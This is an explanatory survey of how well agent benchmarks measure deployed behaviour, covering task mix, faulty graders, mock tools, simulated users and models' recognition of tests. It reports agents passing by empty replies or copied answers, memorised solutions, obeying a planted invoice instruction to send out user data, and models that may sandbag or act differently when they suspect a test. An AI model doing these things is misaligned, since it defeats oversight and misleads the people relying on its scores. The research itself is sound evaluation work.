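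The population that a benchmark should represent depends on the claim it is meant to support. Employment suits a claim about how much of the economy's work agents could do, and is also useful for finding kinds of work that nobody has tested. Present use suits a claim about what agents' users experience now. For deciding whether to deploy a particular agent, both are poor substitutes for the deployer's own requests. The retailer, for example, gains nothing from a benchmark with the correct proportion of legal work. Deployers seem to agree, since 75% of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with real users.

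### A benchmark from one organisation's records

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *RealClawBench* from requests that one organisation's employees made to OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a computer. The researchers made 281 tasks from 76,155 sessions in which the agent used tools. Each task has a reconstructed set of files and a program to grade the result.

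They then sorted these tasks, and those of several older benchmarks, into the kinds of work found in the sessions. One of their measures of the difference is the total variation distance

D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is again the share of real use and qᵢ the share of tests. D is the proportion of a benchmark's tasks that would have to move to another category to match the real mix. It was 27% for RealClawBench and 80% for SWE-bench, so even a benchmark made of real programming problems was a long way from what these employees asked for. WebArena and OSWorld scored 100%, which means only that they had no category in common with this organisation's use.

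Because a benchmark made from a set of sessions is bound to resemble them, Lv and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions that were not used for any of the benchmark's tasks. On these sessions, D for RealClawBench was 26%.

Reducing 76,155 sessions to 281 tasks meant discarding 99.6% of the sessions. The filtering was likely to remove requests that needed private services, passwords or a graphical interface, and those whose results only a person could judge. The remaining tasks resemble the original sessions in type, number of turns and number of tool calls. They may be easier or harder than the discarded requests, but nobody can check this without a way to grade those too.

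### When the wrong mix changes the score

Reading tasks and records can supply p and q, but not the failure rates, and these determine how much a wrong mix matters. Among the categories that a benchmark does test, wrong weights can move the overall failure rate by at most

D × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate)

For the first retailer's suite, D was 65% and the failure rates ran from 1% to 40%, so the weights could have changed the result by up to 25 percentage points. They changed it by 15. If the agent had failed equally often on every kind of request, the mix wouldn't have affected the result.

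Lv and colleagues tested 14 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of the tasks. Its score was 65.9% when they gave each of 31 subtypes equal weight. This reweighting changed no model's score by more than 2.9 points.

Larger changes in the mix of tasks could still matter substantially for some models. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, solved 45.7% of the tasks overall, but 56.1% of those that involved answering questions about data or code and only 25.1% of those that involved creating files. An office that mainly wanted new files would see a success rate about half the overall score. Opus 4.7's results varied less, from 58.7% to 70.1% across the five main task types. The same skew can therefore affect one agent's score much more than another's, and an auditor can't determine the size of the effect from the tasks alone.

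Omitted categories are harder still because they have no failure rate to put into the formula. *TerminalWorld* (2026) has 1,530 tasks for agents that work through typed commands. It includes everyday jobs such as managing cloud servers, which are rare among the 241 tasks of Terminal-Bench, an older benchmark written by experts. This gap is a good reason to test agents on cloud servers, but someone would have to run agents on the missing kinds of work to learn whether Terminal-Bench scores are too high or too low.

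### Passing by doing nothing

Even the right mix of tasks gives the wrong failure rate if the tasks or graders are faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such faults. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve its tasks exactly when it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader passes all successful runs and no others.

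Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results. The team then ran experiments to measure how some of the flaws affected scores.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task with no permitted solution | 38 points too high |
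| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Graders accept irrelevant text and some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wanted something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result was an unchanged database, so an agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. A database check alone can't distinguish a proper refusal from an empty reply. A stricter grader could also require the agent to look up the ticket and explain the rule. A later version, τ-bench Verified, corrected dozens of invalid tasks, according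 to *A Matter of TASTE*.

KernelBench's coverage gap is in its grader, not its list of tasks. Its tests varied the numbers in the inputs but not the inputs' shape, so code that would fail on other shapes passed. Under the checklist, designers should measure how much of the code their tests run, vary every relevant property of the input, and test each branch of a user's workflow. An agent benchmark therefore needs tasks that cover the kinds of work and graders that cover the ways of getting each task wrong.

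The most extreme case was SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Its designers had not fully separated agents from the grading material, so an agent could score 100% without solving any of the jobs.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained after this review.

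The new audit examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

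The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were hard for its model. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. If they were all impossible, no model could legitimately score more than 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The choice of problems also meant that the audit looked mainly for overly strict tests. Overly lenient tests would tend to appear among the problems that o3 solved every time. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Yu and colleagues that agents had passed 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct fix.

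OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training, because the tasks come from public projects. Reading the benchmark could not have revealed this problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which together are worth 6.2 points. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a feature that the task never mentioned, from a later version of the software. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Whether a task is a fair test or a test of memory can therefore depend on the model.

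OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which covered the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about one person's audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

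The engineers and the AI agents differed most over tests that check too little of the requested feature. The engineers called this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Because such tests inflate scores and overly strict tests lower them, the overall share of broken tasks doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low.

The best result on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks. If about 219 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 75 of those. It may have benefited from lenient tests, remembered the solutions or guessed what the tests checked for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied the answer from the project's record of past changes, and that this discovery led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to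 drop the benchmark from its rankings. An auditor would need the records of the individual runs as well as the tasks to separate these causes.

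## How faithful sandboxes, mock tools and simulated users are

A benchmark with fair tasks and accurate graders still gives the wrong failure rate if its simulated customers are politer than real ones, or its mock payment service is more reliable than the real one. This is s ≠ d in the earlier formula, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't fix it. Researchers measure the mismatch by giving the simulated and real versions the same task and comparing the results. They have done this most thoroughly for tools and customers, and least for whole websites.

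### Stored replies

The simplest mock tool always returns the same response. A mock order lookup, for example, describes the same 64-dollar kettle whatever order number the agent sends. A better version is a small program that stores a table of invented orders, so it can record a refund and show it at the next lookup. This program gives exact, repeatable results, but it contains only the behaviour that someone thought to program.

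Testers can also record a real tool's replies and play them back. These replies are authentic, but the agent may send a request that nobody recorded. *Firefly* (2026), a method for producing training data from real online services, uses a language model to compare each new request with the recorded ones. If a recorded request means the same thing, the agent gets the stored reply unchanged. If the requests differ in a minor detail, such as the file format, the model writes a new reply based on the stored ones. Any other request gets an error. In Firefly's evaluation, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones.

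Replaying recorded tool responses is unfair to agents that take an unusual route, because they get errors for requests that the real service might have answered. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) avoids this by sending requests to the live tool once the agent departs from the recording. That is fine for looking up an order, but a live refund tool would pay out real money.

### Tools played by a language model

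A language model can imitate a tool that nobody has programmed or recorded. Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach for safety testing in 2023 with ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 played the tools and another model looked for dangerous actions by the agent. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified could really happen. That is a good yield for a search for faults, but the figure doesn't show how many real failures ToolEmu missed, because the reviewers started from the ones it had found.

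Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested the imitation directly. They took 400 tool calls from 167 programmed environments and gave seven language models the stored data before each call, the call itself and the tool's code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. Running the code supplied the correct answers. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2:

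| Changes the call makes to the data | Reply exactly right | Data exactly right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

All seven models were nearly perfect when the data stayed the same and much worse when it changed. The test is strict, because one wrong field counts as a miss, and some correct values, such as the time of the call, may not have been in the information supplied. The models also ran without extended reasoning. But a model that usually gets the reply right and the data wrong is a poor substitute for a real refund tool. It might report refunding 64 dollars but leave the refund marked as unpaid. If the agent checks the order and issues the refund again, the tester will record a double refund that the real shop's software would have prevented. It is safer to keep the data in an ordinary program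 and let the model write only the text.

Comparing a simulated tool's replies with real ones by their wording can miss errors such as a wrong amount. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), which imitates more than 7,000 real services, scores its replies by how closely their words and meaning resemble the real ones, so a reply that confirms a refund of $640 could score well when the real one confirms $64. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a judge model more specific instructions, telling it to allow live figures to vary and to check whether the imitation reproduces empty results and errors.

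Mock tools based only on a tool's documentation reproduce errors poorly. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, on 50 recorded interactions, half of them unsuccessful. Before each comparison, the researchers restored the data to its state at the time of the real call, so any difference came from the tool. The documentation-based version returned generic errors where the real server returned specific codes. An agent can correct its request after an error like "order numbers have eight digits", but has to guess what went wrong after "invalid request".

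Simulated tools matter to a benchmark score only if they change the verdict. *Gecko* (2026) used a judge model to decide from records of runs whether the agent had succeeded. The judge correctly classified 96.7% of successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when another model simulated them. It correctly classified 87.5% of failures in both cases. An agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time would therefore score about 80% with real tools and 75.5% with simulated ones. That error is small enough for rough comparisons, but it is larger than the failure rate of the first retailer's agent.

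### Simulated customers and real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, which normally uses a simulated customer. First 451 people played the customers, and then 31 language models played the same customers with the agent unchanged. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

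This may be because simulated customers write differently from people. In the transcripts, only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as the customer were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers tend to supply their name, email address and order number at once, while a person may write only that they need help with a return. The agent then has to find out which order they mean, and it can make mistakes in doing so. People also complained when things went badly, whereas simulated customers were more likely to suggest another approach.

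Using a more capable model doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues also instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more like theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates were less like those with human users. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than people did, apparently because they followed the brief poorly. A simulator can therefore lower the agent's success rate without being more realistic.

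*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the model that simulates the user can change an agent's score by nearly nine percentage points. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the agent's model and the simulator at the same time could therefore think the agent had improved when the simulated customer had only become easier to serve.

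They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes in five simulated runs, from none to five, so the simulated success rate was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but the overall rates were close only because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Within the six groups of tasks, the simulated and human rates differed by 15.1 points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

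Some of the difference at the bottom is probably luck, since a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. Luck doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39% as easily, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so chance alone should have raised that group's rate.

The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, although the first figure comes from only 22 participants. A coverage report won't reveal such a gap unless it lists ways of writing as well as types of request.

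Participants in both studies played customers from written instructions, and may have forgotten parts of a task that a customer with a real problem would remember. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. Real customers might therefore succeed more often than the participants did, or less often if they are angrier and in more of a hurry.

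Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to see whether the ranking holds. The retailer could improve on this by comparing the simulated messages with its support logs, which show how its own customers write.

### Copied websites and live ones

Developers often test browser agents on copies of websites that they run on their own computers. *Back to Basics* (2026) includes a set of 65 such sites, some filled with public data and the rest with invented data. The sites are all set in the same fictional town, and an action on one can affect another. For example, a purchase produces a receipt in the webmail and a payment at the bank. Every run starts from the same state.

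According to *WebForge* (2026), copied websites lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays of live ones, and so make agents look more robust than they are. *WebChoreArena* (2025) still uses copied sites because its tasks involve collecting details such as product listings and review counts. On a live shop, these change so often that a correct answer soon becomes wrong.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61.3%, and four of the others completed about 30% each. Developers had been reporting success rates close to 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. WebVoyager also uses live websites, so this gap is not a measure of how sandboxes differ from reality. WebVoyager's tasks were easier, and its automatic grader was too generous. A simple program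 that searched Google and opened one of the results could solve 51% of a sample from WebVoyager and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents shop, book and apply for jobs on 144 live platforms, and blocked only the final request that would have placed the order or sent the application. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, far below its reported scores in sandboxes such as WebArena and OSWorld. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of replacing live sites with copies. But the recordings show obstacles that copied sites usually lack, especially checks designed to block automated visitors. In many runs, the agent also reached the last confirmation page but stopped without submitting.

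The fairest comparison would run the same tasks on a live site and its copy. *Back to Basics* comes fairly close. It tested six versions of an agent on copied and live sites, but with different tasks on each. All six versions used the same small model. In four of them, a planner chose each step and an executor carried it out.

| Version of the agent | WebArena-Lite (copied sites) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebVoyager (live) |
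|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, one trained executor | 36.4% | 33.9% | 65.5% |
| Planner, several specialist executors | 34.2% | 26.1% | 69.2% |
| Planner, executor trained on task-based examples | 34.2% | 23.2% | 62.1% |
| Planner, untrained executor | 30.7% | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Single agent, untrained | 27.1% | 17.9% | 45.5% |
| Single agent, trained | 20.3% | 8.6% | 32.8% |

The copied sites rank the agent versions in the same order as Online-Mind2Web, apart from a tie, and in the same order as WebVoyager except that the top two are swapped. The success rates are very different. On this evidence, a developer could use copied sites to choose between versions of an agent, but not to tell a customer how often it will succeed. The rankings might match less closely for agents built on different models.

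Live sites are realistic, but tests on them are hard to repeat. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the older Mind2Web dataset, 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. *Back to Basics* dropped 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because they were impossible, used outdated wording or involved a dictionary site that blocked the agent. It also moved the dates in 64 tasks forward by three years and replaced a grading model that its developer had retired. Such repairs can change a score as much as improving the agent would. One version of the agent scored 60.3% on the full WebVoyager set and 69.2% on the reduced one.

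### Empty accounts, absent colleagues and tools that never fail

A sandbox can imitate each tool correctly and still put the agent in an unrealistically simple situation. If an invented customer has only one order, the test can't show whether the agent would pick the right order for a customer who had bought two kettles. If the sandbox has no outside network access, the agent can't follow a courier's tracking link. When the agent transfers a case to staff, the mock tool reports success and the run ends, whereas a real colleague might be away until Monday or send the case back with a question. An empty account may also suggest to the model that it is in a test.

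Mazumder and Lia point out that most benchmarks also assume that tools work. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios using AgentCheck, which records a normal run and then repeats it with one of the tool's replies changed. On average, the agents handled 92% of the visible faults, such as timeouts and refused permissions, but only 47.5% of the cases where the tool returned old, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data with no visible error. When asked for the current population of India, three of the five presented a figure from the 2011 census as current, although the tool's reply included the year. The scenarios with bad data were written for the test, so these percentages don't show how often agents would make such mistakes in real use.

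Frequent faults can add up over a conversation. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected tool calls at random and found that even a 10% rejection rate noticeably lowered scores on both short and long tasks. The refund conversation about the kettle needs four tool calls. If each call independently had a 10% chance of failing, about 34% of such conversations would include at least one failure.

Testers sometimes remove faults from the results as well. Before analysing agents' failures on Terminal-Bench, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded about 27% of the recorded trials because of problems such as sandbox crashes and model provider interruptions. This is sensible when comparing models, since a sandbox crash isn't the model's fault. But the retailer's agent will also depend on a model provider, and an interruption could leave a customer waiting for a refund.

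Even the harness can be unfaithful, if it differs from the one in deployment. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a harness in which models often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run, so the tool never ran and the model had invented the result. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in that harness, and in 93.5% when it used its native format for tool requests. A retailer that tested its agent in a benchmark's harness might find a serious fault that the agent doesn't have in deployment.

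### Faithful enough for which claim?

Nobody can make a sandbox realistic in every respect, and no single claim requires it. As Singh and colleagues write, "fidelity is always fidelity to a claim". In their robotics example, a simulator may produce convincing pictures without getting the physics of contact right. The refund agent's mock payment tool likewise needs different features for different claims.

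| Claim about the agent | What the mock payment tool must do |
|---|---|
| It asks for the customer's approval before paying | Record when each refund request arrived |
| It refunds the right amount | Record the amount and the order |
| It doesn't refund the same order twice | Show earlier refunds when the agent looks up the order |
| It recovers safely from a timeout | Sometimes pay without replying, then show the payment at the next lookup |

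The instantly responding tool from the first section is enough for testing approval and amounts, but it can't test timeouts, and a crude simulated timeout could be worse than none. When a real payment service fails to reply, it may or may not have sent the money. If it has, an agent that simply tries again refunds 128 dollars for a 64-dollar kettle, whereas a careful agent first checks whether the refund went through. If the mock tool's timeouts always mean that no money has moved, retrying always works, and the test rewards agents for retrying without checking. In AgentCheck's trials, automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success with timeouts from 30% to 100%. Automatic retries are a good fix for a tool that only looks things up, but they risk paying twice if the tool sends money.

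The same goes for the choice between copied and live websites. A shopping assistant that uses other companies' sites has to deal with checks that block automated visitors, so leaving them out would inflate its score. The retailer's refund agent works through the shop's own tools and never encounters these checks. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends choosing the environment to suit the question and reporting it as part of the claim. Testers should hold conditions equal when comparing models, and keep the agent fixed while changing one condition at a time when studying robustness.

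### The case for unrealistic tests

In a sandbox that copied the shop perfectly, faults would be as rare as they are in the shop. If the payment service sends the money but no reply in one of every 1,000 refunds, the retailer would need about 300,000 realistic runs to see this fault 300 times. A mock tool can produce it in every run, so 300 runs are enough. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) stores a plan of faults with each task and repeats it exactly, so testers can make the conditions harder without changing the task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also specifies which faults a retry can fix, since an agent should retry after a brief network failure but not after a service has suspended its account.

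The fault occurs more often in the tests than in deployment, but testers can correct for this by reweighting, as they did for disputed deliveries. If the agent pays twice in 20% of the 300 runs, that adds only 0.02 percentage points to the failure rate in deployment. Reweighting can't correct for a simulated timeout that behaves differently from a real one.

Sandboxes are also the only safe place for the most dangerous tests. ClawBench's method of blocking the final request works only if a single request does the damage, so Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with several irreversible steps. In one AgentCheck scenario, the agent has to summarise an invoice, and the tool's reply contains a hidden instruction to send the user's data to an outside address. Nobody should run this test with real customers' data. In scenarios of this kind, the five agents passed 78% of the time on average, and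 even the agent that did best overall failed two out of ten.

An unconvincing simulation can still expose a fault. An agent that obeys a clumsy instruction in an obviously fake invoice has a weakness that an attacker could use. A false alarm mostly takes up the time of whoever checks it, as with the third of ToolEmu's findings that reviewers rejected. However, developers who fix a failure that could not happen in real use may make the agent needlessly suspicious of ordinary customers. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a real attacker can write a better invoice and keep trying.

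## Whether models can tell a sandbox from deployment

An obviously fake invoice may also show the agent that it is in a sandbox. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes what the agent does, a suite can include every kind of request on the list and still not measure how the agent would behave in deployment.

Suspecting a test could make an agent more cautious or less. It might refuse a doubtful refund because it thinks someone is checking, or approve one because it concludes that no real money will move. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also mentions models that underperform on purpose or exploit the test to cheat.

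Suppose the refund agent's failure rate is *a* when it takes a conversation for a test and *b* when it doesn't. Let *t* be the share of sandbox conversations that it takes for tests, and *u* the share of real ones. If nothing else differs between sandbox and shop, then

deployed failure rate − sandbox failure rate = (t − u) × (b − a)

For example, an agent might fail 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of sandbox conversations and 10% of real ones, its failure rate is 1.8% in the sandbox and 4.6% in deployment. The gap disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behavior.

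### Three ways to measure recognition

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

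Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer transcripts and 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, so models released since may well do better. The scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.83 from 2025, because the transcripts and questions had changed.

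The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether transcripts from GDPval came from a benchmark or from production, it said "benchmark" at least 89% of the time. But when they asked whether the motivation was to get a practical task done or to measure performance, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time. Both answers are reasonable, since GDPval is a benchmark made of requests that professionals wrote. Every model also judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so a comparison that takes its real and artificial conversations from different models partly measures differences in those models' style.

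Models may also recognise a test by its format rather than its purpose. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models on 500 of the 2025 chat transcripts. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used prompts that paired both benchmark-style and casual formats with both test and real purposes. The best score fell to 0.622, and some of the models that had done well before did no better than chance. A model that relies on format could mistake a real customer's tidy form for a test.

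Another method is to search a model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being in a test. This catches unprompted suspicion, but a lack of remarks is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models questions from an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no such remark. Yet in all six, the model's internal values separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The prompts that looked most test-like internally were hardly more likely than others to draw a remark. Frequent remarks are harder to dismiss, and Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

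The third method is to show a model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test, so 50% means the model can't tell them apart. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) prefer this comparison to rating transcripts one at a time, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real conversations as tests.

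The order of the transcripts in a pair can affect which one a model chooses. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon found that Sonnet 4.5 chose the artificial transcript 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Showing each pair in both orders evens this out, but the pairwise results still differed from separate ratings. When Sonnet 4.5 rated the transcripts separately, no artificial one scored above any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. In pairs, it chose the artificial one 28% to 45% of the time. The experiment used only ten transcripts of each kind per comparison, but it suggests that a win rate near 50% doesn't prove a model couldn't spot the test unaided.

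### Real coding tasks in a copied environment

A test can look artificial because the environment is implausible, with tools that return odd results or users who write like examiners. It can also look artificial because hardly anyone would give a model that task outside a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two.

One group of researchers wanted to know whether models working as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They started from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one language model (the auditor) plays the user and simulates all the tools. To make Petri's sessions more realistic, they inspected the requests that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sends, then copied Claude Code's instructions and tools.

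Next they took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, had a language model summarise the task in each, and ran those tasks in the copied environment. This gave them sandbox sessions with real tasks to compare with the original sessions.

| Sandbox session compared with a real one | What could give it away | Result when models picked out the test |
|---|---|---|
| A task that AISI staff had really set | Environment | The best model was right 62% of the time, and most were below 50% |
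| An opportunity to sabotage safety research | Environment and task | Every model usually picked the right one |

The copied environment alone was therefore hard to detect. In the sabotage sessions, the models' reasoning often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject. These results come from 2025 Claude models and one organisation's coding work. Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise such sessions more easily.

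Some models also mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of the research scenarios without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Often the model then carried on as if the situation were real. AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested. This result is consistent with models that don't sabotage research, but also with models that hold back whenever they suspect a test.

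### Real requests that look like tests

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task is less of a problem than suspicion caused by the environment. A request that looks like a test in the sandbox should also look like one in deployment, so *t* and *u* in the formula rise together and the gap stays small. An agent that suspects a test whenever someone asks for a refund on another person's order will suspect one in the shop too, so the sandbox correctly measures how it behaves in the shop.

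Kissane and colleagues provide some evidence that real requests can look like tests, at least to a model asked to look for them. They gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real transcripts and asked which was more realistic. It ranked harmful chats lowest, chats with users in unusual or vulnerable situations in the middle, and ordinary coding sessions highest. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

Other evidence from the same work is less favourable. Kissane and colleagues also sent Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful chats, and only about 1% of the responses mentioned a test, far below Sonnet 4.5's rate in AISI's scenarios. Single messages and long research sessions are too different for a fair comparison, and a model can be suspicious without mentioning it. But if models really are less suspicious of harmful requests from real users than of those in a sandbox, *t* is larger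 than *u* and the argument fails.

The argument also requires the tested tasks to occur in deployment. The retailer can use the argument because customers do try to claim refunds on other people's orders. A test in which a model could stop its own shutdown has no everyday counterpart for comparison. Even if a model is equally suspicious in tests and deployment, its suspicion can still cause harm. The Claude models, for example, mistook real companies' systems for part of an exercise.

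### Making the sandbox harder to spot

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, in which a second model checks each action the auditor is about to take, such as sending a message or inventing a tool's reply. If the action seems too implausible, the filter sends it back for rewriting before the tested model sees it. The filter is meant to remove clumsy users, inconsistent tools and obvious traps, but keep unusual authority or conflicting goals when the scenario needs them. Anthropic admits that the boundary isn't always clear.

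On Claude models, the filter cut the rate of remarks about tests by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the scenarios by hand cut it by 21.7%, and doing both cut it by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 10.5% with both. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a current version of the tool, leaves the filter off by default, so knowing that someone used Petri isn't enough to determine how realistic the sessions were.

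Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual use. In tests of whether a model would cheat on an impossible programming task, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, a larger increase than the filter achieved. The judge flagged tests as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

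Realistic wording alone achieved less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to give the auditor more natural user messages. Single messages became harder to distinguish from real ones, but whole conversations did not, because the scenarios were still harmful and the exchanges had an unnatural structure. A retailer that copies the spelling mistakes in its support logs may get the same result if its simulated customers still steer the conversation too directly towards the behaviour being tested.

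*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two further changes. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next action, and a copy of the tested model explains what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor then revises the draft, and the copy chooses the more realistic of the two versions. The main experiment developed four drafts in parallel, with two rounds of criticism each, then compared the four resulting versions in pairs until one remained. The other change, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code, while the auditor supplies what the model sees.

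| Tested model | Win rate, general scenarios | With critique refinement | Win rate, coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every figure is well below 50%. For DISH, only the gains on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were large enough to rule out chance. In the coding scenarios, using both changes gave every model its highest win rate, though GPT-5.5's was only 9%.

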